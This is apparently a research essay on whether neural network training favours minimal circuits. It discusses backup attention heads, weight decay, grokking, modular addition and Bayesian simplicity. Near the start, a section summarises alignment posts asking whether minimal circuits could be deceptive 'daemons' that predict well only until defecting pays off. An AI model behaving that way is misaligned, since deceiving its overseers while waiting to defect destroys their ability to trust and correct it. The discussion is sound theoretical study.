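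Natural dropout is harder to combine with the other explanations as a main cause, because it requires training to have favoured compensation as a way to survive damage. The exchanges between heads do not settle this, because redundancy may have come first and made them possible. If a model already has spare copies, one of them can lose its function with little effect on performance, and ordinary updates may let that happen. For natural dropout to be the main cause, heads must have started breaking before the redundancy developed. Someone could establish the order from checkpoints by measuring how well other heads covered for head 4.6 from the time it formed, and comparing that with when heads in the model first began to lose their roles.

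## The idea that training finds small circuits

Spare copies and backup heads are surprising to anyone who expects training to find the smallest circuit for a task. AI alignment researchers have discussed minimal circuits since at least 2018, but the early posts did not claim that training finds them, and most later evidence supports weaker claims than that.

### What the minimal-circuit posts asked

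In his 2018 post *Open question*, Paul Christiano asks whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon". A Boolean circuit is a loop-free arrangement of logic gates, such as AND and XOR. A daemon is an algorithm that has its own goals and solves the problem only to further them. It might predict well while doing so keeps it in use, then stop once it could gain from predicting badly.

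Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit could not be a daemon, because a daemon uses some of its gates to decide whether to predict well, and a circuit without that step would be smaller. This is hard to prove because the daemon's reasoning might be mixed in with the useful computation, or even encrypted, in which case no efficient procedure could turn the daemon into the smaller circuit.

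Christiano did not think real training selects for small circuits. Christiano wrote that the question had little importance in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity rather than small circuits. The post's example is weight sharing, where a network uses the same weights in many places. This shortens the network's description but saves no gates, since a circuit needs a separate set of gates for each place.

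In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argued that some minimal circuits would be deceptive. He reasoned that if the fastest way to solve a large and varied set of tasks is to run a learning algorithm on the data for each one, then the minimal circuit for the whole set contains a learning algorithm, which may find a deceptive model for one of the tasks. A small learning algorithm does not necessarily find small models. To complete the argument, he merged the tasks into one task with the same minimal circuit.

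One commenter questioned the assumption about learning, since a circuit with the right answers built in would not have to search for them. Hubinger replied that, with enough tasks, a table of answers would need a larger circuit than a learning algorithm. Another commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception, so it also applies to any other behaviour that the circuit shows on one of the tasks.

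Hubinger was assessing a proposal to prevent deception by penalising the amount of computation a model uses, and thought that tasks varied enough to defeat the proposal could arise in many realistic settings. But both posts are about what a minimal circuit would be like, and neither gives a reason to expect gradient descent to find one.

### Size, running time and description length

Hubinger treats minimal circuits as the fastest programs in his post, but distinguishes the two in the comments. A giant lookup table can be fast but makes a very large circuit. Description length, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, differs from both speed and circuit size.

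The parity of eight bits shows how the three measures diverge. Parity is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a circuit can use two-input XOR gates, as well as AND and OR gates with any number of inputs, and that negating an input isn't counted. The table compares three ways to compute parity.

| Method | Gates | Steps, with gates working in parallel | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
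| Chain: combine the bits one after another | 7 | 7 | Shortest: one rule, repeated |
| Tree: combine pairs, then pairs of pairs | 7 | 3 | Slightly longer |
| List: check for each of the 128 odd inputs | 129 | 2 | Longest, if written out in full |

The chain and the tree are equally small, the list is fastest, and the chain has the shortest description. Size and description length diverge further as the input grows. A chain for a million bits needs 999,999 gates, but its rule is still to flip the answer whenever the next bit is 1.

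### Four claims about training

At least four claims go under the idea that training finds small circuits:

- Smallest circuit: among the networks that fit the data, training finds one that uses the fewest parts.
- Soft penalty on size: training makes larger circuits less likely, but other pressures can outweigh this.
- Low weight norm: training favours networks whose weights have a small sum of squares.
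- Simple functions: training favours functions with short descriptions, however the network implements them.

The soft penalty can apply either to the circuit a network actually uses or to the smallest circuit that could compute the same function. A network that computes parity ten times and averages the results uses ten times as many parts as it needs, but the function it computes still has a small circuit and a short description.

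A low weight norm can also require more parts. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and is trained only on 1 + 1 = 2. Training first reaches weights of about (0, 2), which fit the example. Weight decay, a standard penalty on the sum of squared weights, then moves them to about (1, 1). The sum of squares falls from 4 to 2, while the number of weights in use rises from one to two. The model now also adds correctly in general. For 1 + 3 it gives 4, whereas the earlier weights gave 6.

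### Simple functions fill more of parameter space

The claim about simple functions has direct experimental support. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that classify strings of bits. Before training, one can give a network random weights many times over and record which function it computes each time. The frequencies form a prior over functions, which depends on the architecture and on how widely the initial weights vary. If *K*(*f*) is the description length of a function *f*, the prior roughly satisfies

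$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)}$$

The number of functions with description length *K* grows like 2<sup>*K*</sup>. With *a* = 1, the bias towards simplicity is just strong enough to offset this growth. With a smaller *a*, complex functions dominate because there are so many of them. When Mingard and colleagues lowered *a* by spreading the initial weights more widely, the networks generalised worse. They also combined the prior with a measure of how well functions fit the data, which accurately predicted what networks learned through gradient descent.

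Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, explains why such a bias helps a Bayesian learner, which considers all possible weights at once and shifts probability towards those that fit the data. For any good predictor the network can represent, let *C* be minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of parameter space that gives nearly the same predictions. If one setting in a million does so, *C* is about 20 bits, and the learner's total error over the dataset exceeds the predictor's by at most about 20 bits, plus a small tolerance per example. A function that depends on only a few weights leaves the others free to vary, so it fills more of the space and has a lower *C*.

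Whether *C* behaves like the length of a program is an open question. Bushnaq conjectures that a learner based on programs could match one based on a neural network with a fixed overhead, but expects the converse to fail for some architectures. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* reports that Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob criticised an oversimplified version of the argument in Bushnaq's slides. Hänni and Vaintrob have since worked out their own result about circuits.

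### A circuit prior for Bayesian learning

*A circuit prior in NN-bayes* announces a talk by Hänni on joint work with Vaintrob. Their result is that Bayesian learning with neural networks has a circuit prior, so it needs little data to learn a function with a small circuit, even if the network is far larger than necessary. The result holds only for certain scalings of the prior and has other caveats.

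Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, give a precise theorem. It covers fully connected networks with a fixed number of layers and *d* binary inputs. The weights start with a Gaussian prior, and the output is an average over the *N* neurons of the last hidden layer. If *L* is the network's mean squared error over all inputs, the complexity of a target function is

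$$s = \limsup_{N\to\infty}\; -\frac{1}{N}\log \Pr(L \le \varepsilon)$$

In other words, a network with random weights comes within error ε of the target with a probability of roughly *e*<sup>−*Ns*</sup>, so *s* is the cost per neuron. The theorem shows that three statements are equivalent for a family of targets:

1. The cost *s* grows no faster than some power of *d*.
2. A network whose width and weights grow no faster than some power of *d* computes the target accurately.
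3. The Bayesian learner reaches low error from a number of examples that grows no faster than some power of *d*, whether its network is infinitely wide or only that wide.

Vaintrob and Hänni show that a small network implies a low cost by cloning the small network. Suppose a network of width *W* computes the target. A much wider network can do the same if many of its neurons imitate each of the original ones, with a little random variation. The chance that a random neuron fits this plan depends on *W* and *d* but not on *N*, so the cost per neuron stays moderate however wide the network is.

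For the converse, they start with an infinitely wide network that has learned the target and sample a moderate number of its neurons. They keep the few directions in which the data shaped those neurons and replace everything else with fresh noise from the prior. The resulting small network agrees closely with the original on every input.

The theorem supports a soft penalty on the size of the smallest circuit that could compute a function, but it does not imply that a trained network uses few parts. The cloned network is full of near-copies, and adding more leaves the penalty per neuron almost unchanged.

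It also does not establish whether gradient descent behaves like the Bayesian learner. Under the announcement, a commenter asked about the parity of 1,000 bits, which by their count takes roughly 2,000 gates. According to the replies, a Bayesian learner can learn it but gradient descent cannot. One reply adds that networks trained by ordinary methods can learn parity if they must also output the parities of smaller groups of bits, and that experiments on this had reached 16 bits. A function can have a small circuit, a short description and a fast algorithm and still be impossible for gradient descent to learn unless training also rewards the intermediate steps.

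The scaling also matters, because in another common infinite-width limit a network acts like a fixed kernel method, which cannot develop new features. Such methods need far too many examples to learn parity, even though small networks can compute it.

Vaintrob and Hänni decline to call their result a theorem about circuit complexity because their proof doesn't preserve depth and tracks size only coarsely. The preference for small circuits holds only up to a power of *d*, the number of input bits, so it can't distinguish a circuit with *d* parts from one with *d*² parts. For a 100-bit input, those circuits would have 100 and 10,000 parts.

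### Grokking and weight norm

Much of the evidence on low weight norm comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to give correct answers on new data only much later, and then quite suddenly. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to competition between a circuit that memorises the training examples and one that has learned the general rule. The network learns to memorise first, but the general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally large logits with a smaller parameter norm. With weight decay, training minimises

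$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where θ stands for all the weights and α sets the strength of the decay. Once both circuits fit the data, shifting strength from the memorising circuit to the general one lowers this total.

The theory predicts that memorising is more efficient than learning the general rule below some critical dataset size, because each extra example gives the memorising circuit more to store while the rule stays the same. Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113, in which 113 and its multiples count as zero. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed a larger norm to produce the same logits, but networks that had learned the rule did not.

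Varma and colleagues also took networks that had learned the rule and continued training them on a small part of the data. Below a threshold amount of data, accuracy on new data fell to near zero, and the threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay. Among 200 networks trained from scratch on slightly more data than the estimated critical size, at least six reached only middling accuracy on new data. Varma and colleagues had predicted the loss of the rule and the middling outcomes before observing them, so these results are unusually good evidence that efficiency matters when weight decay is present.

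Efficiency in this sense is about weight norm and does not count parts. In the simplified model that Varma and colleagues use to illustrate the theory, making a circuit's output *w* times as strong multiplies its norm by *w*<sup>1/κ</sup>, where κ corresponds to the number of layers in a simple network. If two identical circuits with separate weights share the work equally, the weight-decay penalty changes by a factor of

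$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{2/\kappa} = 2^{\,1-2/\kappa}$$

With κ = 1 the penalty halves, as in the two-weight example. With κ = 2 it stays the same, and with κ = 3 it rises by 26 per cent. In this model, weight decay can encourage a spare copy, discourage it or make no difference, depending on depth.

Researchers also dispute whether grokking requires a falling norm. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while their norm kept rising, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists similar earlier cases. But *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width all grokked at a similar norm, with a standard deviation of about 15 per cent of the mean. These findings are compatible if weight decay is one of several factors that favour the general rule. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged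 grokking without weight decay as the biggest limitation of their theory, and suggested that gradient descent itself might have an effect similar to that of weight decay.

### One algorithm in circuits of different sizes

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, showed that networks can learn the same algorithm with similar weight norms and still use very different numbers of neurons. They trained small networks on addition modulo 31 and estimated how many of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer were in use. If *a*<sub>*j*</sub> is the size of neuron *j*'s outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons is

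$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

which equals 256 if all the neurons have outgoing weights of the same size, and 1 if only one neuron has any.

With Adam, a widely used optimiser, and weight decay added to the gradient, the networks used about 154 effective neurons. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every neuron in the layer, the number rose to 254. The networks learned the same algorithm, and the training loss and weight norm differed by only a few per cent. Accuracy on new data fell from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent.

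Training pushes the network towards a smaller circuit in this set-up because weight decay shrinks every neuron, and a neuron survives only if its gradient is large enough to counteract this. Under ordinary Adam, some neurons receive too little gradient and fade out. Nearly all of the 256 neurons were in use when the network first fitted its training data, but only about 150 to 170 were still in use by the time it had learned the general rule.

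That pressure does not come close to producing the smallest circuit. Starting with the neurons that had the smallest outgoing weights, Sager and colleagues could remove 62 per cent of the ordinary network's neurons and keep accuracy above 90 per cent. The pressure also depends on the optimiser. In a language model with 30 million parameters, Adam with this kind of weight decay left 24 per cent of MLP neurons nearly unused. AdamW, which is commonly used for language models and applies weight decay separately from the gradient, left 0.9 per cent nearly unused.

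### Training that moves away from a perfect network

If training strongly favoured small circuits, it should at least keep a small circuit that the network already has. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested this with small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. They used six artificial languages, including strings of correctly matched brackets. For each language, they took a network that predicted the next symbol with exactly the right probabilities and trained it further on a finite sample.

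Abudy and colleagues compared several objectives. Minimum description length, or MDL, minimises |*H*| + |*D*:*H*|, where |*H*| is the number of bits needed to write down the network and |*D*:*H*| is the number needed to encode the data using the network. The others used the usual prediction loss, either alone or with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1) or on their squares (L2). Because gradient descent cannot minimise |*H*|, they used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to networks and keeps the better ones. The table gives |*H*| for three of the languages.

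| Language | Starting network | After MDL | After L1 | After L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched parentheses | 113 | 113 | 753 | 1,140 |
| Matched parentheses and square brackets | 579 | 327 | 1,629 | 2,248 |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | 1,268 | 1,200 |

Minimum description length (MDL) kept the perfect network or found a shorter one that was nearly as good. The standard penalties led to much longer networks that fitted the training sample better but predicted new strings less well. On matched parentheses, the L2 network's prediction loss was 4.2 per cent lower than the loss from the true probabilities on the training sample, but 10.7 per cent higher on the test strings. Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent on three of the languages, and it too moved away from the perfect networks and worsened predictions on new strings.

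This is strong evidence against the smallest-circuit claim, at least for these networks, since training started at the small solution and moved away from it. It is weaker evidence against a soft penalty, which might exist and still be outweighed by a slightly better fit. |*H*| also doesn't measure circuit size alone. A weight of 0.1 adds little to |*H*| because it can be written as 1/10, while 0.02234 adds more because it becomes 1,117/50,000. Gradient descent could not add units or connections in these experiments, so any increase in |*H*| came from weights that take longer fractions to write.

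### Circuits in models trained to be sparse

Another way to judge the size of ordinary circuits is to compare them with circuits in models forced to use fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero. They then pruned these models and ordinary dense ones down to the smallest circuits that could still do a set of simple tasks. At a similar pretraining loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller on average.

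Ordinary training therefore produces circuits much larger than the smallest ones that pruning can find in an equally good model. But the factor of 16 probably overstates how much extra computation the dense models do, because a neuron in a dense model often has several unrelated functions, and a circuit has to include the whole neuron even if it uses only one of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes the similar point that one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each.

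In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) estimated how much mixing there can be. Their five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations can contribute at any token. When they trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron combined the work of about 150 sparse neurons. So counting neurons can give very different circuit sizes for much the same computation.

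The circuits in the sparse model were small. Korznikov and colleagues extracted circuits for 15 prompts, and in 14 of them 50 or fewer neurons were enough to give the predicted word at least 95 per cent of its original probability. The median was 12 neurons.

Imposing sparsity reduces redundancy but may not remove it. In the OpenAI models, ablating the few parts in a circuit severely impaired performance on the task, so the rest of the network could not fully compensate. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", for which their model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. An 11-neuron circuit alone reproduced 95 per cent of that probability, but with those neurons set to zero, the rest of the model still gave "eat" about 20 per cent of its original probability.

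That remainder is a total effect, so it could come from neurons that were already supporting "eat" or from others that became active after the ablation. The model's design allows the second possibility, because if an ablation in an early layer weakens one of the eight most active neurons in a later layer, the ninth can take its place.

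## Whether redundancy counts against small circuits

Deletion experiments look like direct evidence against the idea that training finds the smallest circuit for a task. The argument has two premises:

1. A smallest circuit has no removable part. If someone could delete a part and lose nothing, the rest would be a smaller circuit that did the same job.
2. Trained models have many parts whose removal costs almost nothing.

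If both premises are true, training does not find the smallest circuits. It does not matter why a behaviour survives a deletion, because the first premise concerns only the size of the loss, and spare copies, backups and standing counterweights can all keep that small.

The first premise follows from the definition of the smallest circuit, but not from the weaker claims about training. A soft penalty on size would make removable parts less common without eliminating them. A network with the lowest possible weight norm can still contain them, and a network can compute a simple function using more parts than it needs. Finding removable parts therefore directly contradicts only the strongest claim.

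Plenty of evidence supports the second premise. *INCRT* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Voita and colleagues, who removed 38 of the 48 heads in a translation model and lost only 0.15 BLEU points. Michel and colleagues could remove only about 20 per cent of the heads in their translation model before quality dropped noticeably, so apparent redundancy varies widely between experiments. *INCRT* also argues that the transformer architecture makes redundancy necessary, because each head's attention matrix mixes two components and it takes several heads to separate them. But if the model needed the extra heads to do this, removing 38 of them should have done more damage.

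*Learning to Forget Attention* provides another kind of evidence by measuring how well a linear formula predicts attention outputs. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score was 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for GPT-2 medium. About a third of heads scored above 0.8, and a quarter scored below 0.5, which means those heads mostly retrieved something new. The paper's explanation is that training rewards a model for retrieving the right information, whether or not the retrieval was necessary.

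The phrase "almost nothing" is the weak point in the second premise. Most deletion experiments measure the drop in performance on one task, or use a coarse measure such as accuracy. Training minimises the average loss over all of its data, so a part that looks superfluous in these experiments may still help to lower that loss.

### Heads with other work to do

Wang and colleagues suggested in a footnote that two heads could be interchangeable on a narrow task but do different work on the rest of the training data. The smallest circuit for all the data might then include both. The following is an original estimate, not a published result, of how much other work a head would have to do to justify its weights.

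A head in GPT-2 small has four weight matrices, for its queries, keys, values and output. Each connects the 768 dimensions of the residual stream to the head's 64 internal dimensions, so the head has 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights, leaving out the biases. Storing each weight in 8 bits takes about 1.57 million bits. Language-model loss is usually in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats, so the head costs about 1.09 million nats. If the training data contain 10 billion tokens, which is an assumption about GPT-2 and not a documented figure, the head repays its cost when it lowers the average loss by

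$$\frac{1.09\times 10^{6}}{10^{10}} \approx 0.00011 \text{ nats per token}$$

A head could reach this threshold by helping on only one token in a thousand. It would need to lower the loss on those tokens by 0.11 nats, for example by raising the probability of the right token from 0.50 to 0.56. Someone testing the head on a few hundred sentences of another kind could easily see no benefit.

Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, is far above the break-even threshold. When McDougall and colleagues ablated its direct path to the output, GPT-2 small's average loss on ordinary web text rose by 0.0102 from about 3.03. That increase is more than 90 times the threshold. Ablating only the head's indirect paths, through later components, raised the loss by 0.0016, about 15 times the threshold. A learner penalized 8 bits for every weight would still keep this head, even though it works against the right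 answer in the sentences about Mary and John.

The head's benefit is also an average of helpful and harmful effects. In the appendices to their preprint, McDougall and colleagues report that 10.7 worsens the prediction on almost as many tokens as it improves it on. Most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. Heads 8.10 and 9.5 are harmful on most tokens, but their average direct effect is still beneficial. Even with a large random sample of predictions, an experimenter who counted how often a head helped, instead of measuring how much, could therefore decide to remove a useful one.

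The 8 bits per weight are a convention, and another way of counting could give a higher figure. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that some code can describe a model and *n* examples together in about λ log *n* nats more than it would take to encode the examples with their true probabilities. The learning coefficient λ measures how precisely the weights have to be set, and it cannot exceed half the number of weights. With 10 billion examples, a weight could therefore add up to ½ log *n*, or 11.5 nats, instead of the 5.5 nats in 8 bits. This would double the threshold to 0.00023, which is still only about a fortieth of what head 10.7 contributes directly. The theorem assumes independent examples and a model that can represent the true distribution exactly. Neither assumption holds for language models, so this calculation is only a check on the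 order of magnitude.

The estimate shows that a head can be useful enough to justify its weights, but not that the model uses as few weights as possible, since a more compact design might provide the same benefit. It also covers only one head, which is known to be active across ordinary text, so each backup head would need its own measurement.

Usefulness on other tasks cannot explain every case of redundancy. Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer model on a single task, so none of the eight induction heads in its second layer could have been serving another. The seven weaker heads did help with that task, since removing them all increased the model's errors about 200-fold. But the model also reached near-perfect accuracy when only one of the eight was active throughout training. This means a much smaller circuit for the same data existed, and ordinary training did not find it.

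### What weight decay charges for a copy

Even a head that does nothing new may survive, because ordinary training doesn't penalize the number of heads. Training often includes weight decay, but whether this discourages copies depends on how a component's output grows with its weights.

Suppose a part's output is multiplied by *c*<sup>*L*</sup> when all its weights are multiplied by *c*. The number *L* is its degree. Replacing the part with *k* identical copies that share the work equally means each copy has to produce 1/*k* of the output, so its weights shrink by a factor of *k*<sup>1/*L*</sup>. Adding up the squared weights of all the copies gives

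$$\frac{\text{squared norm of } k \text{ copies}}{\text{squared norm of one part}} = k\cdot k^{-2/L} = k^{\,1-2/L}$$

This extends the earlier result for two circuits to any number of copies. With *L* = 2 the ratio is 1, so weight decay neither encourages copies nor removes them. An ordinary MLP neuron with a ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs unchanged and blocks negative ones, has degree 2 because its output is proportional to both its input weights and its output weights. In a gated MLP, a neuron with a ReLU gate would have degree 3, so weight decay would discourage splitting it into copies.

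An attention head is a mixture. Its value and output matrices multiply each other, so this part has degree 2, and several heads can share the work at no extra cost. The query and key matrices decide where the head attends. If a copy is to attend to the same tokens with the same strength, these matrices have to stay at full size, however little the copy contributes to the output. Write *V* for the squared norm of the original head's output-value part and *Q* for that of its query-key part. By this calculation, which is also original, *k* copies have a squared norm of

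$$V + kQ$$

If *V* and *Q* are equal, the weight-decay penalty for two copies is 50 per cent larger than for one, and the penalty for eight is four and a half times that for one. Weight decay therefore puts some pressure on duplicate heads, but only through the weights that control attention.

The calculation assumes exact copies with separate weights, no biases, and a penalty that training minimises. But backup heads in GPT-2 small are not exact copies of the name movers, and AdamW does not exactly minimise the usual penalty, because it keeps weight decay separate from the gradient. If the calculation is roughly right, raising the weight decay should reduce duplication among attention heads more than among neurons in ungated MLPs. No experiment described here has tested this.

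### Modular addition with every frequency

In some tasks, a network with many apparently redundant parts is the best one by the standard that training approaches. Modular addition is a well-studied example. The network receives two numbers *a* and *b* and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by a prime *p*. Trained networks usually solve this with waves. They represent each number as a position on a circle, add the two angles, and score each possible answer *c* by

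$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

where *k* is the frequency, or how many times the wave goes round as the number runs from 0 to *p*. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer. This is true for every frequency from 1 to (*p* − 1)/2, so any one of them is enough to solve the task.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked why trained networks find this method and how many frequencies they should use. Their answer is based on the margin, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds the highest wrong score on the worst-case example in the data, with the total size of the weights held fixed. By an existing theorem, the networks that minimise the training objective approach the largest possible margin as the penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero.

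They proved that in a network with one hidden layer of at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons, every maximum-margin solution uses all the frequencies, and each active neuron uses only one. For *p* = 71, there are 35 frequencies, and the construction in the proof uses 280 neurons, or eight per frequency.

Using all 35 frequencies separates the right answer from the wrong ones much better than using one. With a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores cos(2π/71), or 0.996, so the gap is only 0.004. Which wrong answer comes closest depends on the frequency, so averaging over all 35 lowers every wrong answer's score to −1/70. The gap is then 1.014, about 260 times as large.

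Deleting any one of this network's 35 frequencies would leave every answer right and shrink the gap by less than 6 per cent. The network is nevertheless optimal, and removing a frequency makes it worse by the measure it optimises. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would find that each frequency was removable and might conclude that the network was full of waste. Each frequency is a complete circuit for getting the answer right, but they are not exact copies, since each makes different near misses.

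The result depends on how one measures the size of the weights. The neurons in the proof square their input and multiply the result by an output weight, so their output has degree 3 in the weights. Morwani and colleagues cube the length of each neuron's weight vector and add the cubes, so splitting a neuron into smaller ones with the same combined output doesn't change the total. Under ordinary weight decay, which squares the lengths instead, using 35 frequencies would reduce the total output by a factor of about six for the same squared norm. All 35 would still beat a single frequency by a factor of about 44, but some number in between might beat both.

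A few frequencies seem to give most of the benefit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, for addition modulo *n*, choosing a number of frequencies proportional to log *n* at random is enough to make the probability of every wrong answer small. For *n* = 71, log *n* is about 4. Under an ordinary penalty, the best network could therefore have several redundant circuits but not all the possible ones.

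What networks learn in practice depends on how they are trained. With the cubed measure, Morwani and colleagues found that trained networks came close to the predicted margin and used every frequency. In a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, about 90 per cent of a typical neuron's strength was in one frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that two-layer networks trained on all input pairs spread their neurons almost evenly across the frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the result as majority voting, in which each neuron's output is biased and the biases cancel when there are enough neurons.

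The optimiser also affects how many frequencies a network depends on. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients to be equal for every neuron, the network spread its dependence over more of its leading frequencies than the ordinary network did. A preference for a particular function cannot explain this difference, because both networks were learning the same function.

Morwani and colleagues' proof is about the best possible network and does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches it. The task it covers is unusually symmetric, and many different circuits are equally good at it. Language has no obvious counterpart to the task's 35 interchangeable frequencies, so the proof shows that redundancy can be optimal but not that GPT-2's backup heads are.

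### Error correction and Bayesian simplicity

The maximum-margin network uses extra parts to score better. Extra parts might also make a network simpler in the Bayesian sense, where a solution counts as simple if it occupies a large share of the space of possible weights. Daniel Murfet made this argument in the 2024 post *Simple versus Short*, using computer programs instead of neural networks.

In Murfet's set-up, a universal machine runs a program written on a tape, but it may misread a symbol each time it reads the tape. The learner's parameters are the probabilities of each possible misreading. An ordinary program is the point where these probabilities are all zero, and we ask how far the parameters can move from that point before the predictions get noticeably worse.

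Suppose a program gives a wrong answer whenever the machine misreads one particular symbol, which happens with probability ε. Its loss is roughly ε². A second program does the calculation three times and takes a majority vote. It fails only if at least two of the three readings are wrong, which has probability 3ε² − 2ε³, so its loss is roughly 9ε⁴ for small ε. If the smallest loss detectable from the data is one in a million, the error rate can reach 0.001 in the first program and about 0.018 in the second before the loss is detectable. The second program therefore fills about 18 times as much of the space in this direction. Its advantage grows with more data, because smaller losses become detectable.

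The learning coefficient λ measures this difference. The share of parameter space with a loss below δ shrinks roughly in proportion to δ<sup>λ</sup>, and the Bayesian penalty on a solution after *n* examples is about λ log *n*. An unprotected symbol adds ½ to λ, while the symbol protected by the majority vote adds ¼. A Bayesian learner can therefore assign higher probability to the program that repeats the calculation three times, even though it takes more steps and needs extra code.

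Murfet's post proved a weaker bound, of 1/(*s* + 2) for a symbol when the program can withstand *s* misreadings of it. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, improved this and extended it to several symbols. If *d* is the number of possible kinds of error and the program corrects any combination of up to *C* errors, then

$$\lambda \le \frac{d}{2(C+1)}$$

The mechanism that corrects errors can also add to the total. Suppose a program has 100 unprotected symbols, each adding ½, for a total of 50. Correcting single errors might reduce this to 25, but a correction mechanism with 50 unprotected symbols would add the other 25 back. Murfet and Troiani avoid this problem by choosing which errors can occur, so that the correction mechanism can be free of them. They also have to exclude some errors in the last step, because no later step can correct the program's output. Their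 bound on λ does not cover the case where every kind of error is possible.

A program can also tolerate errors without correcting anything. Murfet and Troiani analyzed a tiny program that checks whether a string contains the letter A. On six short inputs, 24 of the 30 possible kinds of error had no effect when they occurred once, often because they changed instructions that the program never reached. A large share of parameter space may therefore indicate unused parts as well as parts protected against errors.

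One commenter thought the post's argument needed more caveats, because people already understood Bayesian learning as a preference for short descriptions. The post restricts that understanding to regular models, in which different parameters always give different predictions, and neural networks are not regular. Urdshals and colleagues have since connected λ to description length for models like neural networks. In their coding scheme, a weight that tolerates imprecision needs fewer bits, so a program with error correction can take fewer bits to describe even if it has more symbols. They also found that estimates of λ in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters closely followed how much they could compress the models before the loss rose.

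The theorem is about errors in reading the program itself, which in a network correspond to changes in the weights. Another commenter took it to mean that training favours programs that are robust to errors in their inputs, but robustness to misspelled text or to an unusual activation is a different property and might not affect λ at all. A further comment mentions a thirdhand report of a transformer whose layers reduce their output when someone has already added that output to their input. Rushing and Nanda tested this for individual heads and found that some reduced their output and others increased it.

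Results about Bayesian learning also may not apply to actual training. According to a reply in the comments, the formula for the Bayesian penalty has no known counterpart for gradient descent. Murfet writes that it is not known whether neural network training prefers this kind of error correction, and names backup heads as a good candidate for it.

Backup heads are a weaker candidate than they first seem, because the repair that researchers have measured is only partial. Suppose someone weakens a head by a small fraction ε, and later heads restore 70 per cent of the lost score. The remaining error is 0.3ε, and the loss grows in proportion to 0.09ε². The network tolerates a change about 3.3 times as large as it would without repair, but the loss still grows as the square of ε, so λ does not fall. It would fall only if later heads cancelled the small change completely. With 10 billion examples,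 an unprotected direction in weight space adds a penalty of 11.5 nats. Partial repair reduces that penalty by a fixed log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, which is about a tenth. A Bayesian preference for ordinary backup heads could exist, but on these figures it would be much weaker than the preference for a program that corrects errors fully.

### Learning the easiest circuit first

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a write-up of research from the summer of 2023, offers a different explanation. It argues that gradient descent is greedy, following whatever reduces the loss now, and that once training has found a circuit that helps, improving or adding to that circuit is easier than starting again with a simpler one.

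The post compares guessing 20 parameters at once with guessing 10 parameters twice. Suppose each parameter has two possible settings and the loss improves only when a whole circuit is right. Finding two circuits of 10 parameters takes at most 2 × 2<sup>10</sup> = 2,048 attempts. A single circuit of 15 parameters that did the same job would be smaller than the two combined, but finding it could take 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 attempts. A greedy search would usually find the pair first. Gradient descent doesn't guess settings one by one, so the numbers only illustrate how a solution with more parts can be easier to reach.

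This predicts that when a task has two solutions of similar difficulty, a network will learn both. The researchers tested it by combining handwritten digits with patterns, so that each image contained a digit and a pattern, either of which was enough to identify the label. The network learned to use both, at comparable rates.

They had expected to find a change to the weights that disabled one solution without affecting the loss, since the other solution would remain. Instead, moving the weights towards the digit solution left that solution intact but noticeably increased the network's overall loss. The post explains this with a calculation. Suppose each solution gives the right answer a probability of 1 on 90 per cent of images and spreads probability evenly over ten labels on the rest, and that the two solutions fail on unrelated sets of images. The table compares one solution with both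 together.

| | Images with no certain answer | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 10% | 91% | 0.23 |
| Both solutions | 1% | 99.1% | 0.023 |

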